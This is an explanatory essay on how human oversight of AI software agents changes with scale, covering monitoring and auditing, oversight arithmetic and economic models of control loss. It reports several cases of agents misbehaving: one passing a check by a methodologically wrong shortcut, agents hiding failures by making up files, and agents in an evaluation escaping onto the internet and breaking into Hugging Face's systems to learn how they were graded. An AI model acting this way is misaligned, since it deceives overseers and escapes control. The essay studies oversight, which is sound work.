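# How human oversight changes as automated systems take over larger shares of work

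## What overseeing work means and how it can be measured

Human oversight means people monitoring, checking, stopping or correcting work that they do not do themselves. A head chef oversees work by tasting each plate before it leaves the kitchen, and an engineer does so by reading a colleague's program before it goes live. Since 2025 a growing part of office and programming work has gone to software agents, AI systems that carry out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. A software agent can search files, write a program, run it and email the result within minutes, so one person may be responsible for more output than a whole team used to produce. Researchers and managers disagree about whether oversight then weakens, keeps pace or limits how far automation can go. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they measure different things under the same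 name.

Much of the vocabulary comes from the economics of organisations, which has long studied how much of what an owner wants happens in a large firm. Control loss is the part of what those in charge intend that doesn't get done because of distorted messages, differing aims or weak monitoring. Suppose a restaurant owner wants less salt in the food. She tells the head chef, who tells the cooks, but one cook mishears, another thinks customers like it salty, and nobody tastes the soup to check. Economists have modelled control loss formally for organisations with many layers.

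Coordination loss is output lost because parts of an organisation fail to fit their work together, even when all share the same aim. For example, every cook in a kitchen may want table six to eat a hot meal, but the fish may still be ready ten minutes before the steak. More tasting would help get the salt right but wouldn't fix the timing.

The span of control is the number of people, machines or software agents that one supervisor directly oversees. A head chef with six cooks has a span of six. There is no agreed normal span for software agents. Brian Elliott, a former Google and Slack executive who now advises on the future of work, told a columnist in The Irish Times that he had heard engineers should run ten at once, but had learnt to run no more than two or three. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), wrote in *Cloud Next '26* that the company's business customers had moved from asking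 whether they could build a software agent to asking how to manage thousands of them. Elliott was describing only his own practice, and Pichai was introducing a product for managing software agents. Pichai's figure is also per company, so calculating a span of control from it would require knowing how many people oversee the agents.

Capital intensity is the amount of capital (machines, software, computers) used per worker. It rises when a restaurant buys faster ovens and keeps its six cooks, or when an accounts office gives each clerk several software agents. The head chef still has a span of six cooks but has more dishes to check.

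### Steering, monitoring and auditing

People can oversee work before it starts, while it runs or after it ends. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer for the research institute Data & Society, calls these steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing. Its evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test whether software agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary laboratory tasks by methods that scientists would accept. The team writes a task, runs agents on it under fixed conditions, and then reads the outputs, logs and traces (step-by-step records of what each agent did). The team does not watch the agents live, so the fieldwork provides less evidence about monitoring than about steering and auditing.

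Steering means setting limits and giving directions in advance: which folders the software agent may open, how much computing time it may use, which actions need approval, and how much of the method to spell out. Members of the laboratory argued over how much to spell out. A minimal prompt gave the software agent the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made helper functions. The project's supervisor worried that a maximal prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that success would show only that the software agent could assemble parts. In one small experiment, the software agent did a little worse on the minimal prompt but used more tokens, the units of text that determine running costs, on the maximal one. That experiment settles little about prompts, but the dilemma is general, because a person who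 specifies every detail in advance has already done much of the work the software agent was supposed to take over.

In the monitoring example, the software agent labels each moment of a fly's leg movement as stance (foot on the ground) or swing (foot in the air). The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, starts with a plot of the left and right leg tips over two seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in opposition, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. A second plot shows the leg's smoothed speed, with a dotted line at 20 millimetres per second. The leg counts as planted below that line and moving above it. A trained classifier might label the movement as well or better, but with this method Ryo can see the threshold that separates stance from swing.

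Some errors don't show up even in a good plot. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so a software agent that moves data between them without correcting for the difference can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without an error message, and the curves look right. Ryo was inspecting plots rather than a live run, but Passi and Singh conclude from the case that someone supervising a live run needs the few cues that would expose a failure in time to act, which a scrolling log of everything the software does seldom provides.

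In their auditing case, the task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. Laboratory practice is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The software agent returned a tidy file whose values fell within the benchmark's tolerance, so anyone checking only the file would have passed it. When the team read how the agent had reached those values, it found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. Ryo called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With different flies, the same shortcut could have produced a wrong answer in an equally tidy file.

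Checking the steps a system took, as well as its answer, takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating software agents, was given a trivia question about which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The answer was just two city names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages and their log was 7,230 words long. Reading it would take about half an hour at an ordinary speed.

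Passi and Singh draw on these cases and earlier research to name four components of effective oversight. The overseer needs knowledge of what the system can do and how it fails, observation of what it is doing, control over what it may do, and timely intervention when something goes wrong. Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. In the systems they observed, builders put most effort into intervention and some into control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what a software agent has done.

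This evidence comes from one laboratory and a handful of incidents, and it doesn't show how often such failures occur. The laboratory is also an unusually favourable setting for oversight, because the team's job is to find fault with software agents. An office worker who approves invoices between other duties has less time and probably less expertise, and may grow complacent if the system is nearly always right, as Passi and Singh note.

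### How large the automated share has become

Programming offers the clearest dated figures. Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 25% in 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, puts the company's own share at more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines merged into its production code that its records attribute to Claude, its AI model. It considers the figure conservative because the records have gaps and because other automatic tools, rather than people, produced some of the remaining lines.

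Both companies sell AI coding tools, and both reported their own figures. In October 2026 Pichai called Google's percentage "meaningless", saying that AI now influences every part of the code that Google's engineers touch, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

Outside programming, the evidence is about adoption. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling software agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. An organisation scaling agents in one function counts the same as one scaling them in every function, so the 40% does not measure the share of work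 that agents do.

An overseer's workload depends more on the volume of work to be checked than on the share that is automated. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they are a better measure of the workload for someone who has to read the code.

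### Work checked, errors caught, errors escaped

Checking means finding out whether a piece of work is right; economists usually call it verification. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports Google's statement that engineers approve its AI-generated code. This is a claim about the share of work checked. The share of errors caught is a different measure, and so is the number of escaped errors, which are errors that pass oversight and take effect.

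The share of work checked can differ widely from the share of errors caught. Anthropic went back over the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service and found that an automated review of every change would have stopped roughly a third of them. The share could be higher for bugs in general, since every bug in this sample had already got past the safeguards of the time.

An error rate can also fall while the number of errors rises. In the four weeks after Google introduced Argon, a coding agent for its own engineers, the company saw 30% more code changes and a one-third decrease in rollbacks (reversals of changes already made), Pichai said in remarks that appear in Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. He did not say whether the decrease was in the number of rollbacks or in the rate per change. If it was the number, the rate roughly halved.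 If it was the rate, the number fell by only about 13%. Either would be good news, though rollbacks record only errors that somebody noticed. But if the number of changes had tripled, a one-third fall in the rate would have meant twice as many rollbacks.

A worked example shows how the measures diverge. Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours and takes 5 minutes to check each item, which is enough time for 480 items. The reviewer picks items at random and catches 80% of the errors in them, and someone corrects every error caught. At first a team produces 1,000 items, of which 10% contain an error. Then software takes over and produces 10,000 items, of which 2% contain an error.

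| | 1,000 items, 10% with errors | 10,000 items, 2% with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work checked | 48% | 4.8% |
| Errors before checking | 100 | 200 |
| Errors caught | about 38 | about 8 |
| Share of errors caught | 38% | 3.8% |
| Escaped errors | about 62 | about 192 |
| Error rate of what is released | 6.2% | 1.9% |

A person who receives a single item is better off, because the chance that it is wrong has dropped from about one in 16 to one in 52. But an insurer or a complaints department, which has to deal with all the consequences, sees three times as many errors. Two people could therefore agree on every number while one says that oversight got worse and the other says that the output got safer, and both would be right.

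The example also separates the reviewer's contribution from the software's. Checking lowers the error rate from 10% to 6.2% with 1,000 items, but only from 2% to 1.9% with 10,000. In the second case, nearly all of the safety comes from the software making fewer mistakes, and if its error rate rose again, this reviewer would do little to offset the increase.

How much better would the software have to be for the number of escaped errors to stay where it was? Once there are more than 480 items, the reviewer in effect removes the errors from 384 of them (80% of 480), so

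escaped errors = error rate × (number of items − 384).

If output rises tenfold to 10,000 items, the error rate would have to fall nearly sixteenfold, to about 0.64%, for no more than the original 62 errors to get through. The error rate has to fall by a larger factor than output rises because the reviewer's fixed effort covers a smaller share of the items.

The alternative is to check more items. At a 2% error rate, holding escaped errors at 62 means checking about 8,650 of the 10,000 items, which takes some 721 hours, or eighteen reviewers instead of one. The time each check takes makes little difference at this scale. If every item took half an hour, like the Magentic-One log, the lone reviewer would get through 80 items and about 199 errors would escape instead of 192. Choosing which items to check could matter much more. One reviewer would be enough if the 480 items flagged as riskiest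 contained at least 173 of the 200 errors.

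## Three views of what happens to oversight

Suppose a clerk in an accounts office used to check 1,000 invoices a month, and a software agent now processes 10,000. Some researchers expect the clerk to become a worse checker, because approving invoices all day is tiring and she no longer prepares any herself. Others think she can manage if she checks only unusual-looking invoices and a random sample of the rest, while other software checks the sums. A third group expects the office to give the agent only as many invoices as its clerks can take responsibility for, and expects taking that responsibility to become most of the clerks' job.

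More than one of these forecasts could come true. The clerk might spend her whole week supervising the software agent and still do it badly. Or oversight might remain effective in programming, where a test can often show whether the work is right, and weaken in medicine, where checking the work takes an expert.

### Oversight weakens

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people get worse at overseeing software agents by working with them. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Samir Passi also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy*. Their argument has four premises:

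1. People have to supervise software agents while they run. Nobody can test in advance everything a flexible system might do, and someone who reads only the finished output will miss errors.
2. This supervision takes attention, a grasp of what the software agent is doing and why, and enough skill at the task to recognise a mistake.
3. Working with software agents wears these abilities down.
4. Current products make approval easy and scrutiny hard. If developers also train on users' approvals, later versions will be even better at winning approval.

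As people hand more work to software agents, they become less able to oversee it, unless developers and employers act to prevent the decline.

Human oversight can weaken within an afternoon. When a software agent asks permission for every step, its user soon clicks yes without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue. People also take shortcuts. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. They also assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are small automatic checks on separate parts of a program. These shortcuts save time and often work, but they let through the unusual failures that a human overseer is there to catch.

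Other losses take longer. Someone who stops doing a task gradually loses skill at it, and a beginner who starts out with a software agent may never learn the task well enough to judge the result. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation: the more a system can do by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Software agents make this harder by producing plans, messages and results faster than anyone can properly review them.

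The fourth premise describes a feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads fluently, and the developer records the approval as a success. Even if nobody intends it, training on many such approvals pushes the system towards confident summaries that are easy to skim, which give the next reviewer less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop, and they give reasons to expect it but don't measure it. They also point to experiments in which software agents hid their failures, for example by making up files. A system that could predict what its overseer won't inspect could leave its failures there.

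The paper argues for a position and supports the third premise by citing other people's findings, some of them from settings very different from the accounts office. One early study measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay with software is different from supervising it. Other evidence comes from developers who report that they struggle to keep paying attention. Neither the study nor the developers' reports show how many errors an experienced overseer misses after a year or two.

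One objection is that people will learn how far to trust software agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. That is a good reason to think the new skill is harder to learn, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it. Their stronger reply may be that the software is changing too fast for people to form stable habits.

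Their remedies show how much the conclusion depends on what employers do. An employer could have the clerk record her own judgement before she sees the software's, or have her process some invoices unaided every week to keep her skills up. It could move people between tasks before they tire, make sure that whoever approves the work doesn't benefit from approving it, and plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Most of these measures use up some of the time the software agent saved. They may preserve oversight, but they make automation less profitable, so a firm under pressure to cut costs has a reason to skip them.

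Competition also matters in the economic case for pessimism. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) concludes that human capacity to check work becomes the scarce factor, because automating work keeps getting cheaper while checking it still takes human time.

Planting errors would be a good way to test the claim that oversight weakens. Suppose an employer uses ordinary software agents, adds none of the remedies, and hides 50 known errors of similar difficulty in their output each month. If clerks who had supervised the software for two years caught as many errors as they did at the start, and as many as colleagues who still did the work by hand, the result would count against Mitchell and colleagues' view. How often the clerks overrule the software would be much weaker evidence, since the rate could fall either because they have stopped thinking or because the software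 has improved.

### Oversight keeps pace

Optimists begin by denying that good oversight means approving every step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) makes that argument directly, and statistics and research on machine checking supply the rest of the case:

1. An overseer doesn't have to approve each action. She has to be able to see what the software agent is doing and to intervene when it matters.
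2. Most actions are routine, so she can keep her attention for the plan, the risky steps and the cases in which the software agent stops to ask.
3. A random sample shows how often the remaining work goes wrong, and the sample needn't grow as fast as the output.
4. Software can do much of the checking that takes no human judgement and pass doubtful cases to a person.

Human oversight work can grow much more slowly than output, so a few people can oversee a large amount of automated work.

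Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It notes that experienced users of its coding tool approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt more often, which it takes as evidence that users can oversee in another way. The company sells that tool, so it has a commercial interest in fewer compulsory approvals. But Mitchell and her co-authors, who have no such product, also think constant requests for permission make reviewers inattentive.

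One alternative is to move the approval to the start. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes Plan Mode, in which the software agent sets out everything it intends to do before it begins. The user can edit the plan, approve it as a whole and still step in later. Reading one plan carefully is probably better than approving thirty requests with little scrutiny. But this works only if the agent then follows the plan, as the developers who took a plan as a reliable guide assumed it would. Someone, or other software, still has to notice departures from it.

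The second premise rests on a familiar way of running an organisation. Economists model hierarchies in which workers solve the ordinary problems and pass only the difficult ones up to a supervisor. The supervisor's workload is then

hours of human work = number of items × share passed up × hours per case.

If output rises tenfold and each case takes as long as before, the clerk's workload stays the same only if the share of cases passed to her falls to a tenth of what it was. She gets 100 cases from either 10% of 1,000 invoices or 1% of 10,000. She is no worse off as long as the software passes her the right ones. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and it regards these pauses as a form of oversight. It also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments. An error that the software agent makes with full confidence would never reach the clerk by this route.

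Random sampling closes part of that gap. Suppose an auditor thoroughly checks 300 random invoices and finds no errors. If 1% of all the invoices were wrong, this would happen less than one time in twenty, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the true error rate is below 1%. This reasoning works almost equally well whether the 300 come from 10,000 invoices or 10 million. At five minutes per invoice, the audit takes 25 hours in both cases.

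However, sampling measures the error rate without removing the errors. Ten million invoices with an error rate just under 1% can pass an audit and still contain almost 100,000 errors. A manager can use sampling to decide when to stop a software agent that has started to go wrong. But sampling gives little protection against a single disastrous payment, which a manager would have to prevent by limiting what the agent may do.

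Machine checking is the most ambitious part of the case because it could in principle cover every item. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, lists several methods from AI safety research. Language models can assess whether a proposed action is safe, other systems can learn when to refer a decision to a person, and a simpler but more reliable AI system can oversee a more capable one. Programmers also use formal verification to prove mathematically that AI-written code meets its specification. Each method leaves some work for people. For instance, such a proof is of little use if the specification is wrong.

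The argument may also look stronger in programming than it would in other fields. Anthropic points out that people can run code, compare versions and review changes before release, whereas checking an answer in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as producing it. If checking an answer takes an expert as long as writing it, referring fewer cases and sampling the rest will save time but leave more of the work unchecked.

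The optimists would have a weaker case if a firm reviewed plans, referred exceptions, sampled at random and used machine checkers, but its serious escaped errors still rose in step with its output. Their case would be weaker still if audits traced most of those errors to items that no software had flagged. The optimists would need to say beforehand whether keeping pace means limiting the number of escaped errors or only their rate.

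### Oversight limits automation

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the optimists that nobody should have to approve every action. They differ about what happens next. In *AI as Normal Technology* they predict that controlling AI will take up a growing share of people's jobs, much as running machines replaced manual labour in factories. Their reasoning, in outline:

1. Approving every action is an extreme form of oversight. It removes most of the benefit of automation, so it either turns into rubber-stamping or loses out to a less safe competitor.
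2. Organisations can use many other controls, including audits, live monitoring, restricted access, automatic stops and actions that people can reverse. People decide what these should protect and respond when they go off.
3. Software that does whole jobs from start to finish is harder to follow and control. Poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and regulation can add pressure where the market falls short.
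4. When software makes a task cheap, people move to work that it can't yet do. Much of that work is specifying what they want and making sure that they get it.

Conclusion: the need for control slows automation and keeps firms from handing over everything, and supervision becomes a large part of human work.

Before the Industrial Revolution most jobs involved manual labour. A factory worker today might monitor an assembly line, program a robot, run a quality check or deal with a breakdown. The comparison is evidence that the kind of work people do can change almost completely. It is weaker evidence about the amount of work, since a factory can raise its output for decades while fewer and fewer people watch the line. Supervision could become most of what people do at work even as the total hours spent on it fall.

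The third premise matters most, because without it firms could stop supervising. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay supports it with the history of self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, pulled ahead. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was heading for closure, and Uber, which had a poor safety record, had to sell its self-driving unit. The essay attributes these outcomes partly to safety, which is plausible, but a handful of companies is too few to show it. Car crashes are also public, whereas a software agent that wrongly rejects insurance claims may do a lot of harm before anyone outside the firm notices.

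Another of the essay's examples is a tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been relying on the doctor's diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example to explain why complex AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. But hospitals were already using the tool when it failed, so poor control had not prevented its adoption.

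Narayanan and Kapoor have since developed the economic side of the argument in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026). They describe programming as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering the result. They argue that AI compresses the middle layer, but that more capable models alone won't remove the other two.

Some arithmetic shows how strong this limit could be. Suppose a new feature takes an engineer 10 hours of deciding, 20 hours of writing code and 10 hours of testing and delivering. If software cuts the writing to nothing, the feature still takes 20 hours, so her output can at most double, and she now spends all her time on the outer layers. In general, if execution took a share *e* of the time and the other layers take as long as before,

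largest possible increase in output = 1 ÷ (1 − *e*).

Lines of merged code per engineer have risen eightfold at Anthropic. By this formula, output could rise that much only if execution used to take at least seven-eighths of the time. Counting lines exaggerates the gain, but engineers may also be giving each change less thought and checking than before. If so, the outer layers were easier to shorten than the sandwich model suggests.

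The safety argument has changed more. In September 2025, the newsletter AI as Normal Technology said that keeping control of AI didn't seem particularly hard and required no scientific breakthrough. It treated this claim as separate from its economic argument, so a reader could accept that adoption would be slow without accepting that control would be easy. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's software agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find out how they were being graded.

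Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, say that known methods would have prevented the break-in. They admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had paid too little attention to risks that arise before release. This weakens the third premise, because the break-in happened even though OpenAI had good reasons to control its software agents and the means to do so. Limiting the premise to products that customers pay for could rescue it, since the break-in happened in testing. Kapoor and Narayanan instead propose making AI companies liable for what their software agents do, setting standards for how the companies govern themselves, and investing more in control. They are cautiously optimistic that, with these measures in place, control can keep up with more capable systems.

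Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, partly as a recommendation, that developers can choose to build AI that works with people instead of replacing them. If that is right, the amount of supervision in future jobs depends partly on what developers decide to build, and a forecast of it could be wrong because developers chose differently.

The view would be hard to defend if firms handed whole jobs to software, cut the hours people spend on supervision, and did just as well as more careful competitors on accidents, customers and legal costs. It would also be hard to defend if careless firms had more accidents but kept their market share, because the harm would not have held automation back. Slow adoption is weaker evidence, since several of the views allow for it. In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan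 says that the reorganisation of work will take decades and has hardly begun even in programming. He adds that the framework holds unless something breaks with the past, such as AI systems that improve themselves. Forecasts this long are hard to test today, though anyone can start counting supervision hours.

### Where the views part

The optimists' plan would make the pessimists' worry about human skill more important. In the earlier example, 10,000 items contain 200 errors and one reviewer has time to check 480 items. If she picks them at random, a fall in her catch rate from 80% to 50% hardly matters. Escaped errors rise from about 192 to 195, because she never sees most of the errors. Now suppose software sends her the 480 riskiest items, which contain 173 of the errors. She catches far more errors at either rate, but the same fall in her catch rate raises escaped errors from about 62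 to about 114.

The table's entries on scale, span of control and capital intensity are inferences from each view's premises. The other entries are closer to what people who hold each view argue.

| | Oversight weakens | Oversight keeps pace | Oversight limits automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | More output leaves less attention for each item | Exceptions and samples grow more slowly than output | Firms hold back where they would lose control |
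| Span of control | One person can nominally cover many software agents but really follows few | Widens as software refers fewer cases | Stays within what one person can answer for |
| Capital intensity | More software per worker means more to oversee and less practice | Some of the added software does the checking | More software per worker turns more of the job into control |
| Human attention | Wears down with use | Lasts if people save it for what matters | Becomes a large part of what employers pay for |
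| Cost of checking | Falls slowly, because checking takes human time | Falls with tests, samples and better tools | Remains high enough to slow automation |
| Machine checkers | Help with routine checks but can give false confidence | Do much of the checking | Are one control among many, with people in charge |
| Nature of software agents | May learn to exploit what overseers overlook | Can learn to stop and ask when unsure | Are tools that people can limit from outside |

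## Do control and coordination losses grow with scale?

When one reviewer faces ten times as much output, each item gets less attention. A growing organisation can hire more overseers, but then someone has to oversee them. Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether more of what the owner wants gets lost as that chain of supervision lengthens. They mostly wanted to know why firms don't grow for ever, so many of their results are about limits on firm size. That is a slightly different question, because a firm may lose a larger share of what its owner intends as it grows and still profit from growing.

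The cost of employing managers doesn't by itself limit a firm's size. If everyone above the bottom level oversees five people, 625 workers need 156 people above them (125 + 25 + 5 + 1) and 15,625 workers need 3,906, or about one overseer for every four workers in both cases. Martin Beckmann showed formally in 1960 that administrative costs rise roughly in line with the size of the firm, as Goubko and Mishin recount in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*. A limit on size would require something else to get worse with each added level.

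### Losses that multiply down the hierarchy

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, proposed that instructions and reports lose something at every level. His motivation came partly from psychology experiments in which people passed a message along a chain. The message lost content on the way, though each person was satisfied that he or she had passed on everything important. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a survey of the field, sets out the simplest version of the model:

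1. One owner oversees *s* managers, each of them oversees *s* more people, and so on. Level *n*, at the bottom, has *s*ⁿ⁻¹ production workers.
2. At each step down, a fraction *a* of what the people above intended survives. After *n* − 1 steps, *a*ⁿ⁻¹ survives.
3. Multiplying the number of workers by the surviving fraction gives

output = (*as*)ⁿ⁻¹,

where 1 is the output of a worker who does exactly what the owner wants.

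If each manager supervises five people and 90% of the owner's intent survives each step down the hierarchy, a firm with four steps has 625 workers. About 66% of the owner's intent reaches them, so they produce as much as 410 perfectly directed workers would. With a fifth step, only 59% reaches the workers.

Output still rises with every new level, because five times as many workers at 90% effectiveness produce 4.5 times as much. The limit comes from wages, which the firm pays in full however little of the owner's intent gets through. Suppose a perfectly directed worker brings in three times his wage, and each level earns one and a half times as much as the level below. Profit, counted in workers' wages, then rises and collapses:

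| Steps down | Workers | Intent that survives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 625 | 66% | 340 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 59% | 1,075 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 53% | 2,595 |
| 7 | 78,125 | 48% | 501 |
| 8 | 390,625 | 43% | −53,571 |

This firm would be most profitable with six steps. But if 95% survived each step instead of 90%, the most profitable firm would have fourteen steps and 6.1 billion workers, more than the world's workforce. It would run out of customers at the assumed price long before reaching that size. Losses that multiply at each step can therefore limit a firm's size, but the limit is extremely sensitive to *a*, the fraction that survives each step, which Williamson assumed rather than explained.

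Meagher's *Generalizing incentives and loss of control in an optimal hierarchy* predicts that improvements in information technology lead to larger hierarchies, and finds support in published histories of the modern corporation. If that holds for newer tools, firms may use them to grow until control loss is a problem again.

A firm could try to avoid the losses by having fewer levels. With a span of 25, two steps are enough to reach 625 workers, and if *a* stayed at 0.9, output would be (0.9 × 25)² ≈ 506. But a manager with 25 subordinates has less time for each, so Williamson also considered a version in which *a* falls as the span grows:

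*a* = exp(−*ks*²).

For *a* to equal 0.9 at a span of 5, *k* has to be about 0.0042. At a span of 25, *s*² is 25 times as large, so *a* falls to 0.9²⁵, or about 0.07. The flat firm then employs 625 people but produces (0.07 × 25)², or about three people's work.

That result depends almost entirely on squaring the span. If the exponent were −*ks* instead, with *a* still 0.9 at a span of 5, *a* would be 0.59 at a span of 25 and output would be about 218. The flat firm therefore produces 506, 218 or 3, against the tall firm's 410, depending on how *a* is assumed to vary with span. Williamson used the squared form to show that larger firms have more levels and smaller spans, and Mookherjee suspects that this finding also depends on that form. Evidence on real spans would be a better guide than any of these assumptions.

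### Why a taller firm need not lose more

People can also fall short of what the owner wants because they would rather do less work. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, built their model on this problem and reached a surprising result. Their argument goes step by step:

1. Each employee chooses what fraction of the week to work. More work means more effort, which employees dislike.
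2. A supervisor divides her time equally among her subordinates. The more time she has for each, the likelier she is to find out how much that person really worked.
3. If she finds out, the employee gets paid only for the time he worked. If she doesn't, he gets full pay. Employees therefore work more when they are likelier to get caught.
4. An owner who supervises everyone herself can't expand for ever. With each new worker she has less time for the others, and they work less.
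5. She can hire supervisors and watch them in the same way. If they face the same wage and the same chance of getting caught as the original workers did, they will choose to work just as much.
6. She can repeat the arrangement at every level, so the workers at the bottom behave the same however many levels stand above them.

An example shows why this pays. Suppose a full week of production work is worth 100. An owner who supervises all week does best with ten workers, each of whom works 80% of the week for a wage of 60. She earns 10 × (80 − 60) = 200.

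Now she turns the ten workers into supervisors and hires new workers below them. The supervisors also work only 80% of the week, so each oversees eight people instead of ten. Each new worker gets a tenth of a supervisor's full week, as the original ten did from the owner. The 80 new workers produce 6,400 and cost 4,800, but the firm loses the 800 that the ten supervisors used to produce, so profit rises by 800, to 1,000. Adding another level, with 640 workers, raises profit by a further 6,400.

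In general,

profit from a new level = (new workers ÷ *n*\*) × (π₁\* − *P*),

where *n*\* is the number of workers the owner would supervise on her own, π₁\* is her profit from doing so, and *P* is the value of a full week of production work. The firm can grow without limit as long as π₁\* > *P*. In other words, the owner must earn more by supervising than she would by doing the production work herself. In the example she earns 200 by supervising and would earn 100 by producing.

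Calvo and Wellisz's result differs from Williamson's because their model treats a supervisor's shortcomings differently. In Williamson's firm, a manager who loses 10% of the message spoils 10% of the work of everyone below. In Calvo and Wellisz's, a supervisor who works 80% of the week covers fewer people, which costs the firm money, but the people she covers work as hard as before. Workers at the bottom miss a fifth of the week whether the firm has two levels or twenty, though the total time lost still rises with the number of workers.

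The result changes if employees can tell when someone is watching and work only then. To get ten workers to work half the week, supervisors watching one worker at a time must spend five weeks watching them. But supervisors also work only when watched, so the level above must spend five weeks watching them, and so on up to the owner, who has only one week to give. However many people she hires, the production workers will never do more than one week's work in total. Calvo and Wellisz therefore conclude that loss of control may limit the size of a firm whose employees know when their supervisors are watching. Unannounced checks remove the limit, because one supervisor can then keep several people working. Whether software agents can tell when someone is checking them matters for the same reason.

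Later economists tested how much the result depends on whether the owner can see how hard supervisors work. Datta (1996), whose work Mookherjee describes, had the owner judge supervisors by their workers' output instead. Tsumagari (1999) gave supervisors overlapping areas so that the owner could compare one supervisor's reports with a neighbour's. Neither found a limit on size under plausible assumptions.

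This gives the optimists about oversight only some of the support they need. Checking keeps up in these models because the number of overseers grows in proportion to the number of workers. In the example, the firm always needs about one supervisor for every seven workers. But the optimists expect human oversight to grow much more slowly than output, and nothing in Calvo and Wellisz's argument shows that it can.

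### When managers affect the work below them

Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, combined Williamson's approach with Calvo and Wellisz's. In his model the firm chooses how many levels to have, how many people each manager oversees, how much they earn and how hard they work. Managers still monitor, but their effort also affects production directly. As Mookherjee writes the model,

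revenue = price × number of workers × workers' effort × effort at each level above.

Effort is measured from 0 to 1 and multiplied across levels, so if three levels of managers each work at 0.9, the workers' output falls by about 27% even if the workers do nothing wrong.

Qian finds that pay and effort are lower at lower levels of the hierarchy. If the firm grows without any improvement in technology, top managers work harder and earn more, while workers put in less effort and earn less, so control loss at the bottom grows with the firm's size.

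Two accounts of Qian's paper disagree about whether loss of control eventually stops a firm from growing. According to Mookherjee, if people can only work fully or not at all, the firm makes everyone work fully and faces no limit on its size. If people can work partially and find full effort unbearable, everyone falls somewhat short, and Mookherjee concludes that these shortfalls multiply from level to level until they limit the firm. Goubko and Mishin, however, say that Qian proves profit keeps rising with size, though by less and less, and that loss of control therefore cannot limit growth.

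The disagreement could lie in whether losses shrink at higher levels of management. If every level loses at least 10%, the share that survives shrinks towards zero as levels are added. But if the lowest managers lose 10%, the next level 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, more than 81% survives no matter how many levels there are. A firm would have good reason to pay for something like the second pattern, because it has few top managers and each of them affects everyone below. Qian's finding that top managers work harder as the firm grows also fits that pattern. The finding doesn't settle the matter, because managers' shortfalls would have to shrink quickly enough from one level to the next, and the firm would have to be able to afford it.

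Mookherjee also objects that the model doesn't explain why a diligent worker's chair should be worse because his manager's manager was lazy. A possible explanation is that managers also plan the work and allocate materials, so a lazy one leaves the diligent worker waiting for wood. The model should then describe those tasks, but it doesn't.

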